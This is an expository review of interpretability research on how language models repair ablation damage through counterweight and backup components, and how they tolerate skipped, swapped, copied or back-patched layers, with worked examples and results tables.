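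The dose $\lambda$ measures how much of the core's normal signal is present. If the core neuron's value is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$, then setting the neuron to $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The table gives the doses for a neuron whose value is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner.

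| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Setting this neuron to zero makes it send a stronger "false" signal on the true statement than any false statement would, and exaggerates the correct signal on the false statement. Replacing the value with an average comes closer to a dose of 0 overall, but some pairs in the models still received doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. A value from a random prompt gives a different dose each time. This may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, though Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse that data.

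### A straight line or a switch

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the verdict. Most of these parts, which they call directions, were single neurons, and the rest were parts of feed-forward blocks or attention heads. To measure a direction's contribution $E$, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the score fell. In the partner run, they set the core to the mirror-image value. $E$ is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

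They propose that each contribution follows a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and the gain $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A direction with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. The next table compares a counterweight (own = 0, $\gamma$ = −0.5) with a spare part that starts contributing only when the dose falls below 0.5.

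| Dose | Contribution of the counterweight | Contribution of the spare part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both contributions rise by 0.5 as the dose falls from 1 to 0, so measuring only the change from a single deletion can't distinguish the counterweight from the spare part. Testing intermediate doses can, because only the counterweight responds to the first small reduction.

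Mistral's neuron 8773 in layer 31 behaves like the counterweight. On true statements, its own contribution and its gain are both about −0.40, so the line predicts a contribution of −0.80 at the normal dose and almost 0 at a dose of −1. The measured values were −0.77 and 0.02.

Of the 81 directions the core could reach, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other components, because the researchers chose directions whose weights raise or lower words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake".

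Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variation at the new doses, and the median error was 9% of a direction's full range. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in most of these directions, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because a curve through the same three points had about one-sixth of the lines' squared error at the new doses. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

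### Are the gains visible in the weights?

If a gain is a fixed property of the network, there should be some sign of it in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes to the residual stream with the vectors that each later direction uses to read from it. Closer alignment went with larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates with the direction's overall effect in the intact model about as strongly as with the gain, so the relationship isn't specific to the gain.

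Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in three counterweights, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The main result was that all three neurons went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it when Ahmad and colleagues reduced or reversed the core's signal. Normalisation could not have caused this, because multiplying a contribution by a positive factor cannot change its sign. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% is compatible with the lower figure because they removed signals, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues note that their limit doesn't apply to deletions.

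They also tested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, using name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, all with negative gains. Head 10.7 had the largest gain in magnitude, −0.89, which was seven times that of the next head.

Head 10.7 is the best-known example of copy suppression, which Callum McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. A copy-suppression head finds an earlier occurrence of the word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. In the indirect object task, it finds "Mary" because the name movers have already raised its logit. Without the name movers' signal, the head attends about equally to both names. The cut therefore weakens the suppression directly, without any mechanism for detecting damage.

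The seven backup heads among the ten responded much less. Five had gains between −0.02 and −0.13, and the other two gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 had the largest gains of the seven, and both had also changed clearly when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers.

### Accounting for the whole loss

Gupta and colleagues used a different approach, which divides the damage among its sources without assuming a straight line. They studied the indirect object task and removed retrieval heads, which find the right name in the text and raise its logit. The fall in the logit difference, which they call the harm $H$, is

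$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

The deficit $D$ is the direct contribution that the retrieval heads have lost. Released suppression $R$ is how much the copy-suppression heads' opposition shrinks. The backup response $B$ is the net change in every other head and feed-forward block, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. A negative $R$, $B$ or $N$ adds to the harm. The equation is exact because $N$ is defined as whatever change the components' direct contributions do not account for.

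In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 and the backup response 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. The harm was therefore

$$H = D - 0.32 - 0.51 - 0.14 = D - 0.97.$$

The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 in the intact model and by 0.09 after the cut. Once these heads stop lowering it, their suppression can't fall any further. When Gupta and colleagues removed 20 or more retrieval heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression.

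Rounding weights can set off a response, just as deletion can. Gupta and colleagues also rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. A developer who looked only at the output would underestimate how much the compression had damaged these heads.

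### Why larger models repair less

The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute different amounts in different models, so removing ten from each would not give a fair comparison. Gupta and colleagues instead estimated the harm to each Pythia model at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits.

In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, which left the logit difference in favor of the right name slightly higher than before the cut. In Pythia-12B it restored only about 0.12, and the remaining 0.38 reached the output. Copy-suppression heads suppressed less after the cut, which made up for about 73% of the deficit in the smaller model and just over 10% in the larger one. The smaller model had more suppression to release, because these heads lowered its logit difference by about 1.1 before the cut, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B.

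In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits in all six Pythia models and tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. They then repeated the experiment while keeping the outputs of the most responsive backup heads at their original values. In a further run, they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed. All values in the table are in logits.

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalisation | Harm | Harm with backups fixed | Harm with both fixed |
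|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up the whole deficit, the 2.8-billion-parameter model made up 46% of it, and the two largest made up 32% each. Most of the decline came between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

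The small models also differ in how they repair the damage. Pythia-410M relies mostly on released suppression, while nearly all the repair in the 1B and 1.4B models comes from the backup response. In the 1B model, a single head accounts for at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads.

The results for Pythia-1B suggest that the two kinds of repair can replace each other. Holding that one backup head fixed raised the harm by only 0.10, although the net backup response was worth 1.02. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised it by another 0.94. The backup head probably restores the right name's score in the ordinary run, so the copy-suppression heads keep lowering that score and release nothing. When the backup head can't respond, the score stays low and the suppression weakens instead. Suppression heads that release nothing in the ordinary run may therefore still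 be able to make up for the loss.

In the largest models, the backup response is small but still reduces the harm from a cut. Holding 34 backup heads fixed in Pythia-12B raised the harm by 0.30, twice the net backup response. This may be because changes in many heads partly cancel out, so the net figure understates how much some of them help. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this.

They suggest that small models overshoot, with the right name's lead rising too high in the middle layers before later suppression brings it down. In the four smaller models, the average lead peaks before the final layer, while in the two largest it is highest at the end. But the peak disappears when they compare the right name with the average of all other words instead of the wrong name. Suppression and overshoot also tend to develop together during training, which fits the explanation without proving it.

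The decline with size also appears in OPT, another model family. After 4-bit rounding of the retrieval heads, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest, compared with a rise from 55% to 91% in Pythia. However, when Gupta and colleagues removed half of all heads at random, they found no consistent trend with size. Each model size also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be unrelated to size.

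### How the cut reaches the other heads

Gupta and colleagues' narrower cut, described earlier, removed the retrieval heads' signals only from the inputs of selected later heads. It did not trigger the backup response, but it did reduce the copy-suppression heads' opposition.

The two groups therefore seem to respond through different routes. Copy-suppression heads read the retrieval heads' output directly, so removing that input is enough to weaken them. The backup heads seem to respond to intermediate components, which Gupta and colleagues have not identified. Their result is evidence against the idea that a backup head directly detects the main head's signal and becomes active when it is missing.

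Rushing and Nanda had proposed a possible indirect mechanism. An early component adds a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head that can do the task does it and adds a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, the first signal remains active and triggers a later head. As evidence, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to copy names. But induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have such replacements, so the mechanism can't apply to every task.

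The weights, by contrast, are consistent with a direct influence on attention. For the ten later heads in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the size of a head's gain and how well its query weights, which affect where it attends, align with the name movers' output. However, the sample is small, and good alignment shows only that a direct link could work. One of the ten, head 11.10, responded largely through head 10.7. Its response was curved at first and became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers.

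### Recruitment or release?

Both 2026 studies found components that oppose the right answer in the intact model and oppose it less after a cut. The evidence for this release is strong for copy suppression, because researchers can measure the opposition before the cut and see it shrink in proportion to the signal.

Opposition of this kind may be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions. If the two contributions are equal in length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next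 layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, much as the dose law predicts. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so copy suppression there must work without it.

The backup heads are harder to classify, partly because the two main studies sort components differently. Gupta and colleagues count only copy-suppression heads as release, and only two of them in each Pythia model. If a feed-forward neuron opposes the answer and then relaxes, they include the change in the backup response. Their large backup response in Pythia-1B therefore isn't proof of recruitment. Ahmad and colleagues sort by gain instead, and a component with a negative gain need not oppose the answer at all. Suppose its own contribution is 0.5 and its gain is −0.5:

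$$E(1) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, \qquad E(0) = 0.5.$$

This component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the core's signal is gone. Deleting components one at a time cannot distinguish it from a dormant backup. It is always linked to the core, but it does not oppose the core in the intact model, so a cut has no opposition to remove. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small may be an example. Its gain is negative, yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it supported the right name slightly in the intact model and more strongly after they removed the name movers.

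Calling compensation "standing" may therefore mean that a component already opposes the right answer, as head 10.7 does, or only that its output already depends on the core, as with the component in the example. Ahmad and colleagues' results support the second, weaker meaning for most of the directions they tested. The stronger meaning fits copy suppression and many of their neurons, but not every backup.

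They acknowledge that their results don't rule out true spares, which are components that have almost no link to the core in the intact model and switch on only after a cut. The counterweights they found restored only 6 to 11% of the lost score in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, so other components could have responded in some other way. A useful next experiment would apply the dose test to the main backup head in Pythia-1B, where released suppression accounts for none of the repair. The head would be part of a standing link if it responded to small reductions in the retrieval signal, or a spare if its response stayed flat and then rose sharply.

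Neither study shows how often either kind of repair occurs in ordinary use. Both use short, fixed prompts and measure the model's choice between two answers at a single word. The largest model in either study has 12 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that bigger models may repair less, but the trend comes from one easy task. Harder tasks that use more of a network's capacity could have more or fewer spare routes.

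## Skipping, swapping and copying layers

Researchers can also rewire a network one whole layer at a time, treating the layer's attention heads and feed-forward block as one unit. They skip the layer, move it to another place in the order, or overwrite it with a copy of another layer, all without further training. The first experiments of this kind used image classifiers.

### Many short paths

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, just as a transformer layer does:

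$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

Skipping block $i$ means setting $y_i = y_{i-1}$. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested this on a trained classifier with 54 blocks. Skipping any single block had no noticeable effect on accuracy, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. In VGG, an older design whose layers do not add their output to their input, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

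To explain this, Veit and colleagues split the network into paths, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later did for transformers. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and skipping one block leaves half of them. VGG has only one path. The error also rose smoothly as they removed more blocks or swapped more random pairs. They compared the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, so that removing a few does little harm.

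Skipping blocks mostly destroys long paths. If $d$ of the $n$ blocks are missing, the share of paths through $x$ blocks that survives is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}.$$

With 10 of the 54 blocks removed, about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks remain, but only 0.04% of those through 27 blocks do. Veit and colleagues found that almost all the gradient in training came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A new network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. The long paths therefore seem unnecessary for training, but a finished network may still use them.

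The comparison with an ensemble is also inexact. *On residual network depth* (2025) points out that the paths share parameters, so they are not independent models. Their contributions also don't simply add up, because the second block computes $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$, which differs from $f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$ unless $f_2$ is linear.

### Fragile ends and a tolerant middle

Language models were similarly tolerant, though not at every depth. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped each pair of neighbours. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, but skipping or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than skipping one layer.

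Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the middle of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. Running the middle layers in random order did less damage than running them in reverse. Running them all in parallel on the same input and averaging the results did more damage than either, and skipping them did the most. The layers evidently still contribute something useful when their input doesn't come from the layer that normally precedes them.

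Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre one was by far the most damaging change. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. That must be partly right, because if the layers were identical, the replacement would have changed nothing. But it doesn't explain why copying was worse than skipping. Repeating one layer pushed the residual stream away from the states that later layers normally receive, which probably caused part of the damage.

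In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped or repeated every possible run of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapsed when the run crossed layer 6, while skipping layers after layer 25 was roughly harmless. Running layers 18 to 22 twice even raised accuracy on a set of exam questions.

### Exchange and substitution

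A model may tolerate different changes to two layers for different reasons. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates two tests that researchers often treat as one. Copying layer $j$ over layer $i$ tests whether $j$ can substitute for $i$. When the two layers are exchanged, both still run, so this tests whether their order matters.

Two-layer networks with an input of 1 show how these tests differ from each other and from skipping.

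| First layer | Second layer | Intact output | Layers exchanged | First copied over second | Second skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Triples | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Doubles | Doubles | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Adds 1 | Doubles | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If a network has two identical doubling layers, swapping them or replacing one with a copy of the other leaves the output unchanged, but skipping one halves it. Swapping and copying therefore don't show whether the network can do without a layer. A doubling layer and a tripling layer can also be swapped without changing the output, but they aren't independent. The tripling layer adds 2 to the stream when it receives 1 and 4 when it receives 2, so the amount it adds depends on whether the doubling layer comes first.

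Garcia measures both changes by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they match. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over next tokens, $p_{i \leftarrow j}$ the distribution after copying $j$ over $i$, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ the distribution after exchanging them. Averaging over prompts $x$,

$$d_{\text{copy}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftarrow j}),\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j \leftarrow i})\Big),$$

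$$d_{\text{exchange}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftrightarrow j}).$$

Copying has two directions, and the distance takes the worse one.

Garcia measured the copying distance for all 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. The distance was below 0.10 nats for 98 pairs, including most pairs within layers 3 to 12. It was smallest for layers 4 and 5, at 0.036 nats, and above 2 nats for every pair that included the first or last layer. Exchanging layers gave similar results in this model, but the results of the two tests differed more in larger models.

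| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 102, up to three layers apart | 31, neighbours only |
| Smallest copying distance | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Smallest exchange distance | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Pairs with copying distance below 0.10 | 0 | 27 |
| Pairs with exchange distance below 0.10 | 18 | 31 |

Layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B have an exchange distance of 0.056 and a copying distance of 0.334, so their order matters little, but neither can replace the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, most neighbouring layers can replace each other. Garcia has no firm explanation for this difference. Longer training is unlikely to be why Llama's layers are more interchangeable, since Qwen3-8B trained on more than twice as much text.

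### Choosing layers to remove

Developers who want a smaller model often remove the layers that look most redundant. Garcia compared several ways of choosing these layers, without retraining the models afterwards. One method, CKA, selects layers with similar activations. The table gives the percentage rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), where smaller is better.

| Layers chosen by | Qwen, one layer | Qwen, three layers | Llama, one layer | Llama, three layers |
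|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange distance | 2.5 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 40.3 |
| Copying distance | 11.2 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 39.1 |
| Similar activations (CKA) | 9.6 | 24.3 | – | – |
| Random choice | 6.6 | 17.2 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

On Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by similar activations worked worse than choosing at random, and exchange worked best of the four methods. But exchange's 10.2% rise comes from a version that picks layers close together. When Garcia spread the choices out, the rise was 15.3%, not far below the 17.2% for the one random set. On Llama-3.1-8B, exchange did no better than a random choice when three layers were removed.

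Averaging the weights of layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the closest pair as measured by copying, raised perplexity by 677%, while removing layer 5 raised it by 5.1%. The two layers evidently do similar work with different weights, and a layer with the averaged weights does not do the work of either.

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, reports an even more extreme result for SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model with 30 layers. He first replaced one layer at a time with the average of its neighbours and picked out nine layers for which this did little harm. He then changed all nine together. Perplexity rose from 22.6 to about 31,000 when he blended in the weights of nearby layers, to 546,000 when he copied a neighbour's weights, and to 969,000 when he set the weights to zero. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 raised it only to 27.

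Layers that look redundant one at a time can therefore be vital as a group, as with the backup heads. The ranking of the methods is much less certain. The test used ten sentences, and the paper labels some of the results "2 layers" but refers to nine in the text. It also gives two figures for the milder change, 19% and 49%. Multiplying the weights by zero should be the same as zeroing them, yet the paper reports a perplexity 16 times higher for the multiplication.

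### Do layers work independently?

The layers of a model may depend on one another even if it still works with them in a different order. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this dependence in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping each layer and measuring how much every later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but second-half layers were about as important for the current prediction as first-half layers. The second-half layers therefore do largely separate work that the output still needs.

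*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) supports the ensemble reading. Most middle layers turn the residual stream by similar small angles, and the angles are smaller in deeper models. Using about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues estimated that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This would happen if each layer made a similar estimate with its own error and the errors partly averaged out. But other mechanisms can produce a similar curve, and they call averaging only the probable cause.

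Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured dependence between layers directly and found a good deal of it. Let $F^S(h)$ be the result of running only the layers in $S$, in their usual order, on the state $h$. The part of the result that needs every layer in a set $T$ is

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h).$$

This measure has the same form as the interaction term for groups of heads. It equals $6 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 2$ for the doubling and tripling layers, so it detects a dependence that swapping them misses.

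Kim and Lim divided the length of $U_T$ by the length of the last layer's actual update. In Pythia-6.9B, this ratio rose from 0.30 before training to 0.54 at the last checkpoint they used for pairs of neighbouring layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. They then subtracted $U_T$ from the residual stream. This did more damage than subtracting a random vector of the same length in all 35 combinations of model and group size.

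That is strong evidence against treating neighbouring layers as independent members of an ensemble. However, $U_T$ comes from runs in which some layers are missing, so the remaining layers receive inputs unlike those in the intact network. The two findings are also compatible, because layers may make small corrections whose errors average out even if each correction depends on the output of earlier layers.

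Tolerance to reordering also has limits. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping blocks of eight middle layers reduced an ordinary model's performance to chance. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training stayed above chance, so training affects how much a model's layers depend on their order.

### Layer sensitivity during training

In the Pythia models, layers become harder to substitute for one another as training goes on. Garcia measured the average gap between copying and exchange distances for neighbouring layers. The gap grew from 0.035 nats at the random starting weights to 0.263 nats at the end of training in the 410-million-parameter model, and from 0.034 to 0.403 nats in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

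In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) measured the effect of skipping single layers, which they call bypass, in five models at five points in training each. For every layer except the first and last, they counted how often skipping it changed the most likely next token.

The layers largely kept their rank order. The median rank correlation was 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last. The effect sizes changed more, and the fifth of layers that changed most typically accounted for about two thirds of the total change. A layer that ranks as sensitive early on will probably still do so later, but its early score is a poor estimate of its final one.

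A larger effect can have two causes. The layer may have come to write a larger update, so that skipping it removes more, or later layers may have become more sensitive to a loss of the same size. Tao and colleagues separated these in six training runs of Pythia-160M. They measured the missing update relative to the residual stream,

$$r = \frac{\text{RMS}(h - h^{+})}{\text{RMS}(h^{+})},$$

where $h$ is the stream before the layer, $h^{+}$ is the stream after it, and RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries. They then applied disturbances of equal relative size at an early and a late checkpoint.

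| Average for Pythia-160M | Step 14,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by skipping a layer | 29.0% | 36.9% |
| Relative size of the missing update | 0.395 | 0.593 |
| Output change after a matched disturbance | 0.0290 | 0.0264 |

The last row uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. Skipping a layer came to matter more because the missing update had grown by half. The rest of the network had become slightly less sensitive on average, although its response to the smallest disturbances had increased. In OLMo-2 7B, by contrast, the missing updates stayed the same relative size, and skipping a layer came to matter less.

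Tao and colleagues tested whether the weaker response occurs because later layers learn to repair the loss of a particular layer. They compared the missing update with disturbances in other directions, and neither checkpoint met the criterion they had set in advance for targeted compensation. Their test covers only some of the possible directions, so it doesn't rule out the self-repair that other researchers found after removing single heads.

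### What an average score can hide

Most of these results are averages over many tokens or questions, and an average can stay almost the same while the model loses a particular ability. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100, and removing a layer raises the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The model then gives the right token only 5% of its former probability in those cases, but the average loss rises by 0.03 nats and perplexity by 3%.

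Removing one layer from Qwen3-8B, chosen by exchange distance, raised perplexity by 2.5%. Garcia found that the model kept about 96% of its original accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, but only 75% on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the exact last word of a passage.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports sharper drops in performance after removing single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers greatly lowered scores on mathematical word problems and programming tasks but had little effect on summarising. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen-2.5-7B often wrote code with unmatched brackets.

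Long answers give a model more chances to go wrong, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B made it worse even at these. Sun and colleagues had also seen an arithmetic error when they ran some of Llama2-7B's middle layers in parallel. The model set up a word problem correctly but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

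Further training restores some abilities much better than others. After removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, Shrestha and colleagues trained the shortened model on answers from the intact one. It recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer. Even when they trained all its weights on mathematical word problems, it solved 51.5% of new ones, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

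An average can also hide gains on individual questions. Westerhoff and colleagues searched for a separate set of layers to skip and repeat for each question, and often found one that corrected a wrong answer. Undoing a single change usually brought the error back, so the layers that matter depend on the question. But some of these corrections may have little to do with reasoning, because on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro the search fitted the changes to the position of the right option, not to the content of the question.

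## Adding backward connections and cutting loops

Running a block of layers twice, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, sends a later layer's output back to an earlier one, a connection the original model doesn't have. This raises the question of whether the model now has feedback in the strict sense, meaning a loop in which a component's output later influences its own input. A heater and thermostat form such a loop because the heater warms the room until the thermostat switches it off.

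### Where a transformer has loops

A transformer has no feedback within one forward pass (a single run of the network over a text). The state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ depends only on the states at positions up to $t$ after layer $\ell-1$. As long as the text stays the same, a change in layer 20 can't alter anything in layer 10, at the same word or later ones, so self-repair is a feedforward effect. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that attention never gives a shallow layer access to deeper computation on the preceding token.

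The loops occur between passes through the network. When a language model writes, it adds each chosen token to the text and processes the text again from the first layer. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), this is the only way for information to move from later layers to earlier ones. The route is narrow because a later layer can use it only by influencing which token the model picks.

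Other loops are part of the network's design. Some models run the same layers several times, and recurrent networks feed a layer's state into that layer's next step. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, added recurrent connections to one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier without loops. They kept its original weights and set the new connections so that the layer would settle towards its state for a known, fully visible object. This restored the network's ability to recognise mostly hidden objects.

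They also tried to interrupt recurrent processing in people by showing a noise pattern right after the image. Without the noise, people named the right category for 80% of objects that were about 35% visible, and the noise made them much less accurate. This method is less precise than removing a connection, because the noise is also a new input to the brain.

### Opening a loop

To open a loop, an experimenter holds the returning signal at its original value. A change in the component can then travel forwards but can't return to it. Suppose a component's output is an outside signal plus $r$ times its own previous output, and the experimenter adds 1 to the outside signal on every pass. The table shows how much the output changes.

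| Returning share $r$ | Loop open | Loop closed, pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | After many passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The immediate effect is 1 in both cases. When $r$ lies between −1 and 1, the effect with the loop closed settles at $1/(1-r)$, and the loop causes the difference from 1. In the second row, the loop removes a third of the change. A later component that removed the same third would produce the same output, so an experimenter has to know that a loop exists before calling the response feedback.

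### Copying a late state into an early layer

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced back-patching to study questions that combine two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. The researchers found that early layers usually identify Lennon and later layers find the spouse. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact needed for the second.

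Back-patching gives the model another chance. The experimenter runs the prompt and stores the residual stream at one position after a late layer $\ell_s$. In a second run, this stored state replaces the one at the same position in an earlier layer $\ell_t$:

$$h_{\ell_t} \leftarrow h_{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s.$$

The model then continues from there with the same weights, so the layers in between process that position again, starting from their own earlier result.

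Biran and colleagues tested back-patching on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it could correct 32 to 66% of these answers. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which pair to use. The direct evidence that the first step finishes too late is also mixed. On the failed questions, the result of the first step became readable at a later layer in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

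*Racing Thoughts* (2024) reports a similar limitation for Gemma-2 on words with several meanings. Choosing a pair of layers for each question improved performance by over 30%, but no single pair did as well across all questions. Copying states into the earliest layers often hurt performance. Freezing the copied state so that the layers couldn't process it further gave very similar results for most pairs, so having the late state available earlier seems to matter more than the extra processing.

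*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used one setting for each task instead of one for each question. It studied three models that take images and text as input and have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each of the five tasks had an image version and a text version, such as counting objects in a picture or words in a list, and the models usually did better with text. The states at image positions gradually became more like those for the matching text, but mostly after later positions had already read from them.

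The researchers copied the states at all image positions from the upper half of the model into the lower half. They tried hundreds of combinations of layers and kept the best for each model and task. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Pixtral-12B gained 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene, but Qwen2-7B-VL gained 0.3 points on recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points. Picking the best of so many settings probably inflates these figures somewhat.

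Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text versions to check whether extra processing alone explained the gains on images. The gains on text were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but some models had little room to improve on text. Qwen2-7B-VL, for example, already solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems in text, compared with 67.6% in images.

When the researchers repeated the best back-patch up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first pass in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and kept falling with each further pass. They attributed this to states drifting further from those the model learned to handle in training. However, they had chosen the layers that worked best with a single pass, which could explain part of the decline.

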